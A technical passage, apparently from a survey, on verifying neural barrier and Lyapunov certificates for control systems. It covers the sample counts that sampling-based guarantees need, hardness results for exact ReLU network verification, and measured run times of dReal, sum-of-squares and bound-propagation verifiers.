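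With the same L and K, six rooms would require an ε of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, which would take at least 460 billion sampled states.

If the method also designs the controller, the inputs count as extra dimensions. For a single heated room, with one temperature and one input, Salamati and colleagues needed a margin of 9.5 with 1,000 samples and had 0.48. With 1.5 million samples, they needed 0.246 and had 0.41, which was enough for a safety probability of 0.8. For a target of 0.9, K was already positive at 10,000 samples. Adding samples adds constraints, which cannot lower K, so no sample size would have been enough.

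Kong and colleagues name two data-driven barrier methods whose sample counts are exponential in n. One is by Salamati and colleagues, and the other is from Anand and Zamani's *Formally verified neural network control barrier certificates for unknown systems* (2023).

Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, reduce the count by spacing the samples unevenly. Their barrier B is negative inside the safe set and zero on its edge. Deep inside, B can rise a long way before a trajectory gets out, so one sample can cover a larger neighbourhood. If the aim is only to prove that trajectories never leave, a state at which B is no higher than −b may lie as far as

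(η + (1 − α)b) / (L_B·L_f)

from the nearest sample, where η is the margin at the samples, α is the rate of decrease imposed there, and L_B and L_f are Lipschitz constants of the barrier and the dynamics. The saving comes from the interior, and in high dimensions there is little interior to save on. The outermost tenth of a ball's radius contains 19 per cent of its volume in two dimensions and 65 per cent in ten.

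Knowing a system's structure can help more. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) deals with systems that preserve order, meaning that if one state is at least as large as another in every variable, it remains so after each step. Heat flow between rooms has this property, since warming one room never cools another. If the certificate also increases with every variable, its value at one state bounds its value at all smaller states. For rooms that start between 17 and 18 degrees, a single check at the state where every room is at 18 covers the whole starting set. The method similarly reduces the other conditions to checks at finitely many points, but their number depends on how finely they have to cover the state set.

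Another kind of structure that can be used is the division of a large network into subsystems. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) builds a certificate for the network from functions for the individual subsystems. Each function has its own margin for unseen data, so the margins depend on the dimension of each subsystem rather than that of the whole network.

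The relevant dimension is that of the set the sampler has to fill. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues design a fault detector for a power network in which the uncertain quantity is a whole disturbance signal, which has infinitely many dimensions. But all their signals come from a formula with one random parameter, so G(r) = 0.142r and the number of samples grows only in proportion to one over the margin. The guarantee covers only the signals in that one-parameter family.

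### The sampler and the running system

Without the conversion, ε is a share of the sampler's draws, and a running system visits states in different proportions. Suppose the samples are uniform on the n-dimensional unit box but the system operates uniformly in the middle half of each axis. Sets of states in that middle region are then 2ⁿ times as likely in operation as in sampling, so the bound cε for a changed distribution becomes 2ⁿε. For ε = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, this is 0.13 in ten dimensions, and from thirteen dimensions on it exceeds 1 and gives no information.

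In high dimensions, few samples fall near the operating point even when the sampler is centred on it. A draw from a standard normal distribution lands within a distance of 1 from the centre 39 per cent of the time in two dimensions, but only 0.017 per cent of the time in ten. The density is highest at the centre, but the region around it has so little volume that almost all the draws fall farther out.

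The sets named in the certificate conditions can be too small for uniform sampling to hit. In the three-room example, the starting temperatures span one degree out of thirteen in each room, so the starting set has a probability of 1/2,197 under uniform sampling. With ten rooms, its probability would be about 7 × 10⁻¹². Six million uniform draws would almost certainly miss it, so the condition on the starting set could fail everywhere in that set without affecting ε. Engineers can avoid this by drawing a separate batch of samples from each set and giving each condition its own ε.

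In the earlier unit-disc example, every converging trajectory entered the small region where the condition failed. In ten dimensions, a region of small probability can be wide. Suppose the system is ẋ = −x, with starting states that fill a unit box centred on the origin. Every coordinate shrinks at the same rate, and after 0.9 units of time all the trajectories are inside a cube 0.41 wide, where they stay. That cube has a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ under uniform sampling, so a scenario guarantee at that level allows the condition to fail at every state the system visits from then on. Rickard and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling trajectories, but their ε still allows a set of bad starting states, which in ten dimensions can also span 41 per cent of each axis.

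The converted guarantee covers every state, so it holds for any operating distribution. But it requires a sampler that gives every ball a positive probability, as Salamati and colleagues point out. Recorded operating data rarely meet this requirement, because a well-run system stays away from much of its state space. Such data make ε more relevant to operation but make it harder or impossible to convert the guarantee into one that covers every state.

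### Smooth certificates with wide margins

One can object that the hidden cube is contrived, because a smooth function cannot jump from well below zero to positive, so near misses must surround any region of violations. If the violations fill a ball of radius 0.1, then g is at least −0.1L throughout the ball of radius 0.2 around the same centre. In ten dimensions the larger ball has 1,024 times the volume, so random samples would land on near misses about a thousand times as often as on violations. A million fresh samples that all pass by a wide margin are therefore much stronger evidence of safety than a million that merely pass.

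The theorem of Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues shows how wide a margin is needed to rule out a violation anywhere. With a million clean samples on the unit box and β = 10⁻⁹, the margin is about 0.005L in two dimensions and 0.62L in ten. As with any holdout check, the margins have to come from fresh samples.

The reply also depends on L, which must bound the slope of g at every state, including unsampled ones. Since g usually involves the dynamics, a bound on L is partly a claim about the physical system. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes that a valid constant is known and supports the assumption by citing methods that estimate it from data. Salamati and colleagues use one such method, computing the steepest slope between pairs of sampled states many times and fitting a distribution to the results to extrapolate to the true maximum.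 If g rises sharply only inside a region that no sample has reached, none of the pairs will reflect the steep slope, so the estimate can miss it.

The three-room example shows how much depends on L. Its test passes for any L up to about 1.75, and the estimate was 1.5. But the theorem requires L to bound the slope of every condition, including the condition that B is never negative, and the published barrier has a slope of about 4.7 where all three rooms are at 30 degrees. The test fails with that value. The conclusion can still be justified, because B is an explicit quadratic and algebra can settle the conditions that involve B alone. The remaining condition, on how B changes from one step to the next, has a slope below 1 in the simulated model, but an engineer who had only the data could not have calculated this.

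Another defence is to accept that small violating regions may exist and try to prove them harmless. *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky, 2018) studies a function V that decreases at a rate of at least aV except in some bad regions, where it may rise. If V rises at some state, smoothness implies that a small ball around that state is also bad. As the trajectory moves, the ball sweeps out a tube inside the bad region. A region of small volume can contain only a short tube, so the trajectory leaves before V has risen much, and V falls overall.

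Liu and colleagues give the example of a planar system that spirals inwards, with a bad disc of radius 0.01. The disc's area is 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, and their theorem allows about 3.9 × 10⁻⁴, so trajectories still converge. The allowed volume is proportional to the cross-section of the tube, a ball in n − 1 dimensions with a radius of 0.0021 here. In ten dimensions, with the same constants, the theorem would allow a bad volume of only about 2 × 10⁻²⁵, and it would take about 10²⁶ uniform samples to confirm that the bad regions are that small. Liu and colleagues call their threshold conservative, and a sharper analysis might raise it.

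Their theorem also requires Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and for the gradient of V, a limit on how fast V can rise, and a speed that is never zero in the region under study. The last requirement is essential because if the system has a resting point inside a bad region, however small, a trajectory that starts at that point never reaches the origin. Ruling out such points again requires a claim about every state.

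## What complexity theory says about the cost of proof

In high dimensions, random sampling needs exponentially many draws to rule out a violation at every state. A sound verifier can use the network's weights to analyze whole regions at once, but complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no sound verifier can check every network quickly. The results below concern ReLU networks, whose hidden units each compute max(0, z) from a weighted sum z of their inputs.

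### Exact verification as a decision problem

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about an input of any size. An algorithm solves it in polynomial time if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One of them is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies every clause of a formula. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, by "or". A computer can easily check a proposed choice, though finding one that works may be hard. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody knows of such an algorithm, and most researchers believe that none exists, which is written P ≠ NP.

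*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) states exact verification as the problem of deciding whether g(x) ≤ τ for every x in a box X, where g is the output of a ReLU network and τ is a threshold. A barrier's condition on a box of starting states, B(x) ≤ 0, has this form with τ = 0. In discrete time, the condition that B never increases also has this form if the dynamics F are a ReLU network, since B(F(x)) − B(x) is then a larger ReLU network.

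One state with g(x) > τ proves that the answer is no, so the search for a violation belongs to NP. A "yes" means that g(x) ≤ τ for every state, and in general nobody knows a short proof of that. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) lists the problem as co-NP-complete, so deciding whether a violation exists is as hard as 3-SAT, and no harder, up to polynomial factors.

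### A formula turned into a network

To prove hardness, Soltanalian converts any 3-SAT formula into a network. Take the formula

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or not X₂ or X₃).

The network has one input per variable, between 0 for false and 1 for true. A variable that appears in a clause has the value xᵢ there, and a negated variable has the value 1 − xᵢ. Each clause gets four ReLUs:

- one for each of its three values, max(0, value − ½), which enters the output with weight ⅔,
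- one for their average, max(0, average − ⅓), which enters with weight −1.

If exactly one of the three values is 1 and the others are 0, the first three units contribute ⅔ × ½ = ⅓ and the fourth is zero. With two ones, the first three contribute ⅔ and the fourth subtracts ⅓. With three, they contribute 1 and the fourth subtracts ⅔. So a true clause always adds ⅓ to the output, and a false one adds nothing. At (0, 0, 1) both clauses are true and the output is ⅔. At (1, 1, 0) the second clause is false and the output is ⅓.

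The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and a verifier has to consider those as well. Let D be the sum of the distances from a clause's three inputs to the nearer of 0 and 1. A little algebra shows that the clause's four units always add up to

min(average, ⅓) − D/3.

Rounding every input to its nearer end never lowers the output. If a clause is false after rounding, each of its three values before rounding equaled the corresponding input's distance from the nearer end, so their average was D/3 and the clause contributed at most zero. If the clause is true after rounding, it contributed at most ⅓ before and contributes exactly ⅓ now. The maximum over the whole box is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses that a single assignment can satisfy.

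The network for the formula above passes verification if its output never exceeds ½. It fails, because the formula is satisfiable. For a formula with m clauses, the threshold is (m − ½)/3, and the network passes exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A fast verifier for ReLU networks would therefore be a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. The smallest unsatisfiable formulas have eight clauses, since each clause excludes only one assignment in eight. One example has all eight patterns of negation on three variables. Every assignment violates exactly one of its clauses, so the network's maximum output is 7/3, below the threshold of 2.5.

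*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that, for networks with one hidden layer and one output, the hardness holds over any input set that contains an open set. Checking a certificate on a much smaller box is therefore still hard in the worst case.

### When the state dimension is small

In Soltanalian's encoding, the state dimension n equals the number of Boolean variables, so the hard networks have many inputs. Engineers often have a wide network with only a few state variables, and they might hope that the proof time is exponential in n alone.

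A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, with respect to n if some algorithm solves it in f(n) × sizeᶜ steps, where f can be any function but the power c does not depend on n. The alternative is a power that grows with n, as in sizeⁿ. For an input of size 1,000 and n = 10, 2ⁿ × size is about a million steps, while sizeⁿ is 10³⁰.

A direct method for verification is of the second kind. A ReLU network is linear on each of many cells, and on each cell a linear programme can find the largest output. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show how to list the cells. Write w for the width of the network, meaning the number of neurons per hidden layer, and ℓ for the number of layers including the output layer. (Froese and colleagues write n for the width and d for the input dimension, which is n here.) Each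 neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off across a hyperplane, and w hyperplanes cut n-dimensional space into at most about wⁿ cells. The next hidden layer cuts each of those cells into at most about wⁿ more. The whole procedure takes

w^((ℓ−1)n) × a polynomial in the size of the network.

The table gives the largest possible number of cells for w = 64, from the exact formula for hyperplanes.

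| State dimension n | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,081 | 4.3 million |
| 6 | 83 million | 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 12 | 4.2 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |

The usual evidence that no cleverer algorithm could keep n out of the exponent of w comes from Clique, the problem of finding k points in a graph that are all joined to one another. Trying every group of k points takes about sizeᵏ steps, and nobody knows an FPT algorithm with respect to k. A problem is W[1]-hard if an FPT algorithm for it would give one for Clique. W[1] is the first in a series of classes, followed by W[2] and so on, each containing the one before. Most researchers believe that all of them are larger than FPT.

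Froese and colleagues prove that verification is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to the input dimension for every fixed ℓ ≥ 2. Their basic reduction is from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose points have k colours contains a clique with one point of each colour. The network has one input per colour, whose value selects a point of that colour. Each point has a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of points have the same sum. The sum of two inputs therefore identifies the selected pair, and the network can give a higher output if that pair is joined. The network's maximum output is k + k(k−1)/2 if the clique exists, one for each colour and one for each pair, and at least 1 less otherwise. The input dimension equals the clique size, however large the graph is, so an algorithm that was efficient for few state variables and networks of any width would find small cliques efficiently in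 graphs of any size.

Some questions about ReLU networks are easier. For a single layer with n input variables, Froese, Grillo and Skutella can decide whether two different inputs ever produce the same output in about (n + 1)ⁿ steps times a polynomial. With six variables, the first factor is 117,649, regardless of the width. But depth alone can make verification hard. The 2026 paper shows that deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard for networks with one input variable if the number of layers may grow.

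### The refuted hypothesis

Froese and colleagues also claimed that listing the cells is "essentially optimal". To support this, they had to show that the exponent of the network's size must grow in proportion to n. If FPT ≠ W[1], W[1]-hardness implies only that the exponent must grow with n, perhaps as slowly as √n. They therefore assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with v variables needs at least 2^(cv) steps in the worst case. Under ETH, no algorithm finds cliques in f(k) × size^o(k) steps, where o(k) is an exponent that grows more slowly than k. The reduction from Clique extends this limit to verification.

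On 26 October 2026, less than two months after the date on their paper, OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. For any fixed clause length, it solves the satisfiability problem in 2^O(v log log v/√log v) steps, times a polynomial. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation, which a Claude model had found ten days before OpenAI's release. Both results come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

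The claim that enumeration is essentially optimal has therefore lost its support, but nobody has shown it to be false. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow notes that, in general, the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true, and the limit on Clique is among the consequences he lists. No known verifier takes w^o(n) steps, and no standard assumption currently rules one out.

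The NP-hardness and W-hardness proofs do not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The NP-hardness results still rule out polynomial-time algorithms unless P = NP. Cook (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that this question remains open, since the new algorithms run faster than exponential time but slower than any polynomial. The W-hardness results still rule out fixed-parameter tractable algorithms unless FPT = W[1].

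The hypothesis implies that second assumption, but the converse is not known to hold. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* credits Downey and Fellows with first observing that if W[1] were equal to FPT, 3-SAT would have a subexponential algorithm. While the hypothesis stood, this was an argument that the classes differ. Such an algorithm now exists, which removes that argument but does not show that the classes are equal. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that a smaller class inside W[1], called M[1], differs from FPT exactly when a version of the hypothesis holds. That version has also been refuted, so M[1] equals FPT. Whether W[1] does too is unknown. Molter still assumes FPT ≠ W[1] and proves seven lower bounds from it for problems on graphs and sets.

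The new algorithm does not help verify networks in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the paper's own parameters, that the algorithm simply tries every assignment until the formula has 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any formula that fits in a computer's memory. Even if the hidden constant in the running time were 1, the exponent for a million variables would still be 97 per cent of a million, which suggests why the gain comes so late. Fortnow adds that the algorithm brings nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Translating a network's arithmetic would run into the same difficulty.

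Two proposed replacements for the hypothesis bear on verification. Molter describes one from Szeider, that no algorithm can find a clique with one point from each row of a k × k grid in 2^o(k log k) steps. If true, it would again rule out solving Clique in f(k) × size^o(k) steps, and the reduction of Froese and colleagues would then restore the limit on verification. The other, which Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) revisit in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, is the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, that no algorithm can solve satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. (This ε is not a violation probability.) The new algorithms are too slow to contradict it. Soltanalian's encoding produces a network whose size is proportional to that of the formula. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, the rule that Brunner and colleagues prove for such reductions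 therefore implies that no algorithm can verify every network of s neurons in 2^(s^0.99) steps. Trying every on-off pattern of the neurons takes about 2ˢ steps. Both replacements are unproven assumptions, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis was for 27 years before it was refuted.

### Noise in the weights

A network built from a formula has weights, such as ⅔ and −1, that fit together exactly. Trained weights have no such pattern, so hard networks might depend on coincidences that a little noise would destroy. To test this mathematically, Soltanalian lets an adversary pick a network, then changes every weight and bias with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005. He asks whether some verifier that is always correct runs in polynomial expected time over the noise for every network the adversary could pick.

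Noise would make the existing encoding unreliable, because a single broken clause changes the maximum by only ⅓, while the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of clauses, m. Soltanalian therefore starts from Håstad's stronger theorem that it is NP-hard to tell formulas that some assignment satisfies completely from formulas in which every assignment breaks at least a tenth of the clauses. The maximum output is then either m/3 or at most m/3 − m/30. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60, about 0.0167m, on each side. Soltanalian shows that the noise shifts the output anywhere in the box by no more than about 0.009m on average. Large deviations from this average are rare, so the correct answer changes with probability at most e^(−m/8), which is 0.0003 for 64 clauses.

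If the fast verifier existed, one could solve 3-SAT by building the network, adding the noise and running the verifier. This would put NP inside BPP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third on every input. If NP is not inside BPP, as most researchers think, random noise does not make every network easy to verify.

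The noise in this theorem is applied once, and the verifier then examines one fixed network. Wurm considers a harder task, in which the verifier must allow for all weights within given intervals, as might be needed after a memory fault. Deciding whether some combination of these weights causes a violation is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for networks whose units output their weighted sums without applying a ReLU. Verifying such networks takes polynomial time when the weights are fixed.

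### What a fast random test can decide

A holdout check needs about ln(1/β)/ε samples and evaluates the network once for each, so for a given ε and β it runs in polynomial time. If this check, or any other fast randomised procedure, could decide exact verification on every network with an error probability of at most one third, it could solve 3-SAT using the networks made from formulas, and NP would be inside BPP. Unless NP is inside BPP, a fast randomised test can therefore only solve a weaker problem than exact verification.

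Suppose the encoded formula has 50 variables and exactly one satisfying assignment. The network's output then exceeds the threshold only at states that round to that assignment, and these all lie in one of the 2⁵⁰ equal cubes that make up the box. As with the hidden cubes of the previous section, a million random states would almost certainly miss them, and the resulting scenario guarantee would be true even though the condition is false.

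The problem stays hard even if an engineer overlooks small violations and asks only whether the condition fails badly somewhere. For the networks built from Håstad's theorem, it is NP-hard to tell whether some state exceeds the threshold by m/60, about five per cent of its value, or every state stays below it by at least as much. Froese and colleagues also prove that approximating the maximum of a network within any constant factor is NP-hard. Sampling takes little computation because it may miss violations that occupy little volume, and tolerating violations of small magnitude would not reduce the computation in the same way.

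The previous section used a Lipschitz constant and exponentially many samples to convert a scenario guarantee into a guarantee for every state. A better theorem might require fewer samples for particular systems. But a method of this kind that worked for every network with only polynomially many samples and polynomial computation would also imply that NP is contained in BPP.

### Worst cases and trained certificates

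NP-hardness means that, if P ≠ NP, every exact verifier is slow on some networks. Engineers may not encounter these networks in practice, and Soltanalian states that the theorem is not a claim about typical trained ones. The hard examples are built from formulas, and their violations can sit in a single corner of a cube with 2ⁿ corners. Nobody has shown whether training a certificate for a satellite or a robot arm produces similar networks.

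The results also describe only how running time grows with network size, so they don't give the running time for a network of a given size. Soltanalian could find the exact maximum of the 32-ReLU network for the eight-clause formula, after adding noise, by examining 8,436 intersections of planes. The table above suggests that enumeration is practical for a certificate with two state variables and one hidden layer of 64 neurons.

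The theorems do not account for designers' freedom to choose what they verify. A verifier for arbitrary networks has to handle whatever an adversary submits, but an engineer needs only one certificate that some tool can check. If a network takes too long to verify, the engineer can train a smaller one, or one with wider margins. Engineers have to find out by measurement whether such a certificate exists for a particular system and how long a solver needs to check it.

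## The measured cost of SMT solving and bound propagation

SMT solvers, sum-of-squares programmes and bound propagators can prove a certificate condition at every state in a region. Each can finish within seconds when there are two state variables and the certificate is small, but with six variables, one of the strongest bound propagators needed 58 hours to prove only part of a stability claim.

### Pruning and splitting boxes

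dReal is an SMT solver that Gao, Kong and Clarke introduced in 2013. It accepts formulas with exponentials and trigonometric functions as well as polynomials. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, use it to check barriers that they have trained as neural networks. They hand the solver the opposite of the barrier conditions, asking for a state x at which

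- x is in X₀ and B(x) > 0, or
- x is in Xᵤ and B(x) ≤ 0, or
- B(x) = 0 and Ḃ(x) > 0.

If no such state exists, the conditions hold. (The last line should read Ḃ(x) ≥ 0. Prajna's function x³ passes the weaker test, and the system in that example is unsafe.)

The solver searches as follows.

1. Start with a box, meaning one interval per state variable, that covers the region.
2. Prune the box. Interval arithmetic computes the range of a formula from the ranges of its variables, and the solver uses it to cut away parts of the box where some constraint cannot hold.
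3. If nothing is left, discard the box.
4. If every constraint holds on the remaining box to within a tolerance δ, stop and answer δ-sat.
5. Otherwise halve the box along one variable and return to step 2 with each half.

If every box disappears, the answer is "unsat", and the certificate has passed.

The two-variable system from *LLM2Cert* illustrates pruning. Its barrier is B = x₁² + x₂² − 1, so a counterexample needs x₁² + x₂² = 1 and Ḃ ≥ 0. On the box where both variables run from 0.6 to 1, interval arithmetic gives Ḃ ≤ 0.05, which does not rule out a counterexample. But at any counterexample in the box, x₂² = 1 − x₁² is at most 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so x₂ cannot exceed 0.8, and neither can x₁. This removes three quarters of the box. On the rest, the upper bound on Ḃ is −0.45, as computed before, so the box contains no counterexample.

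When pruning stalls, the solver has to split the box. Halving every side produces 4 boxes in two dimensions, 64 in six and 4,096 in twelve. Neural networks make pruning less effective, because every state variable enters every neuron of the first layer, which loosens the interval bounds.

Peruffo and colleagues found that the third line of the query was the bottleneck. It contains the most complicated expression and concerns the thin set where B = 0. Their program therefore checks the other two lines first, and checks the third only if those produce no counterexample.

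### Sums of squares

For polynomials there is a method that needs no boxes. The polynomial 2x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂² is never negative, because it equals x₁² + (x₁ − x₂)². In general, a polynomial p of degree 2k is a sum of squares exactly when

p(x) = z(x)ᵀ Q z(x),

where z(x) lists all products of the state variables up to degree k, and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Finding Q is a convex problem called a semidefinite programme. To prove p ≥ 0 only where g(x) ≥ 0, the programme looks for sums of squares s₀ and s₁ with p = s₀ + s₁g.

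Q has C(n + k, k) rows and columns, one of each for every product in z. A quartic certificate for a system with cubic dynamics has a rate of change of degree 6, so k = 3.

| State dimension n | Side of Q, k = 2 | Side of Q, k = 3 | Coefficients to match, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 28 |
| 6 | 28 | 84 | 924 |
| 12 | 91 | 455 | 18,564 |
| 20 | 231 | 1,771 | 230,230 |

For a fixed degree, this growth is polynomial in n, much slower than the growth in the number of boxes. It still becomes a problem because a standard interior-point solver repeatedly factorises a square matrix with one row for each coefficient it has to match. At k = 3, the matrix has 345 million entries for twelve variables and 53 billion, or about 420 gigabytes, for twenty.

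The method can also miss proofs because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. The convex search for a barrier usually imposes stricter conditions than the barrier theorem does. Peruffo and colleagues cite earlier work in which methods of this family, using polynomials of degree 6, failed on a two-variable system called Darboux. dReal accepted their own barrier for Darboux, a network that multiplies out to only a cubic polynomial.

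Semidefinite solvers use rounded arithmetic, so their output must be checked before it counts as a proof. Peruffo and colleagues ran a sum-of-squares package on eight systems with two to eight variables. It found candidates for five, in 8 to 26 seconds each. They checked these with Z3, an SMT solver that handles polynomials exactly. Z3 confirmed one, found a counterexample to another, and reached the 60-second limit on the other three. The candidates had long decimal coefficients of very different sizes, which SMT solvers handle badly.

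### Straight lines through a network

Bound propagation bounds each neuron's output with straight lines, where interval arithmetic uses constants. If a neuron's input z stays between l and u on a cell of the state space, then tanh(z) lies between two lines over that interval. Each neuron's input is a weighted sum of earlier outputs, so the program can substitute one layer's lines into the next. This produces two linear functions of x that bound the network's output from below and above throughout the cell. Each function reaches its extremes at the cell's corners, where the program can evaluate it.

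Bounds on the values of B are enough to check the conditions on X₀ and Xᵤ, which concern only those values. They are also enough for the remaining condition in discrete time, which compares B(F(x)) with B(x). In continuous time, that condition concerns Ḃ = ∇B·f, so the verifier must also bound the gradient. Bounds on a function's values don't limit its slope. For example, 0.01 sin(1000x) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its slope reaches 10.

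The gradient of a network is a product of matrices, one per layer, whose entries contain derivatives of the activation function. For a ReLU the derivative is 0 or 1. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines gradient bounds for ReLU networks with linear bounds on the dynamics. Vertovec and colleagues extend the approach to smooth activations such as tanh.

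Products need a rule of their own. If a ≤ A and b ≥ b₀, then (A − a)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

ab ≤ Ab + b₀a − Ab₀.

The right side is linear in a and b. This is one of four such inequalities, known together as the McCormick relaxation.

A small cell shows how it works. Take a mass on a spring with friction, ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂, and a network with two neurons, B = tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂) − 1. Write s(x) for the derivative of tanh, which is 1 − tanh²(x). Then

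Ḃ = s(x₁)x₂ − s(x₂)(x₁ + x₂).

On the cell where both variables lie between 0.5 and 0.8, s lies between 0.559 and 0.787. Interval arithmetic combines the largest possible first term with the smallest possible second one and gives

Ḃ ≤ 0.787 × 0.8 − 0.559 × 1.0 = +0.07.

The result is inconclusive, and the cell would have to be split. For the linear bound, note that s stays within 0.002 of the line 1.165 − 0.758x on this interval. The product rule turns the first term into at most 0.787x₂ + 0.5s(x₁) − 0.3935, and its counterpart for lower bounds turns the second into at least 0.559(x₁ + x₂) + s(x₂) − 0.559. Substituting the line for s leaves

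Ḃ ≤ −0.414 − 0.938x₁ + 0.986x₂.

The right side is largest at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.8, where it equals −0.094, so the cell passes without splitting. The true maximum of Ḃ on the cell is −0.098, so the linear bound is only 0.004 too high. It is tighter than the interval bound because it accounts for the same x₁ and x₂ appearing in both terms. Interval arithmetic would also have proved the condition, but only after splitting the cell into quarters.

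Vertovec and colleagues apply such bounds to a mesh of simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. For each simplex, the program first bounds B, because the rate condition has to hold only inside the set that B marks as safe. It then bounds the rate of change from above and below, so it can prove either that the condition holds or that it is violated. If the bounds prove neither, the program splits the simplex in two across its longest edge and tries again. The simplices can be checked independently, so a graphics card can process them in large batches.

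Other work makes the splitting itself more efficient. *CLIP-and-Verify* uses linear constraints already available during the search to remove parts of a cell that need no further work.

### Identical networks, two verifiers

Vertovec and colleagues trained a barrier network with tanh activations for each of six systems and gave the same networks to dReal for comparison. They ran everything on one desktop computer with a GTX 1060 graphics card. The fourth column counts every region examined, including those that the program later split.

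| System | n | Neurons per hidden layer | Regions | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 (exponential and sine terms) | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| Barrier 3 (cubic) | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4 (aircraft avoiding an obstacle) | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timed out |
| Darboux (quadratic) | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
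| 2D-Control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | not applicable |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

Bound propagation was between 300 and 400 times as fast as dReal on the systems where dReal finished. Some of the speedup comes from running on a graphics card, which dReal does not use. The last two systems leave the control input free, so the verifier has to show that some permitted input works at each state.

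The running time is the number of regions multiplied by the time per region, and these depend on different things. The Darboux network has about 66,000 weights and biases, fifteen times as many as the networks with two layers of 64, and its regions took 16 milliseconds each, against roughly 1 millisecond for the others. The time per region therefore grew roughly in proportion to the size of the network, but Darboux needed only thousands of regions. The cart-pole, a cart balancing a pole, has one of the smaller networks and the lowest time per region in the table, at 0.7 milliseconds. It was the slowest to verify because it needed three million regions, 119 times as many as the three-variable aircraft with the same hidden layers.

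These are different systems, so 119 is not a general rule for how much computation one more variable adds. But a bigger network mostly increases the computation needed for each region, which faster hardware can offset, while extra dimensions multiply the number of regions.

### Lyapunov functions from two to twelve dimensions

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural controller and a neural Lyapunov function together. It extends the bound propagator α,β-CROWN to handle gradients. One of the improvements is to bound the bell-shaped derivative of tanh directly with lines, which gives tighter bounds than assembling the derivative from a square and a subtraction.

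They prove V̇ < 0 only in the band where V lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂, rather than all the way to the equilibrium. V̇ is zero at the equilibrium, so a bound with any error would fail nearby, and the trained V may not have its minimum exactly there. They also prove that trajectories starting with V ≤ c₂ cannot leave through the edge of the domain. Together, these results imply that every such trajectory reaches the smaller set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and then stays in it. In the systems for which they measured it, the smaller set took up less than 0.1 per cent of the certified region.

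If the program finds a counterexample near either level during a run, it moves that level to exclude the counterexample. Cells that have already passed remain valid because the band only gets narrower. Earlier methods found the levels by repeating the whole verification with different values.

| System | n | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.94 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.00 s |
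| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.64 s |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.94 s |
| Path tracking, large steering limit | 2 | 114 s | 3.77 s |
| Path tracking, small steering limit | 2 | 142 s | 3.67 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | no answer | 76,443 s |
| Planar quadrotor, one level set only | 6 | no answer | 209,504 s |

In two dimensions, the speed-up ranges from 30-fold to 10,000-fold. The α,β-CROWN times are so similar that start-up time probably accounts for much of them. In four dimensions, the proof took 21 hours.

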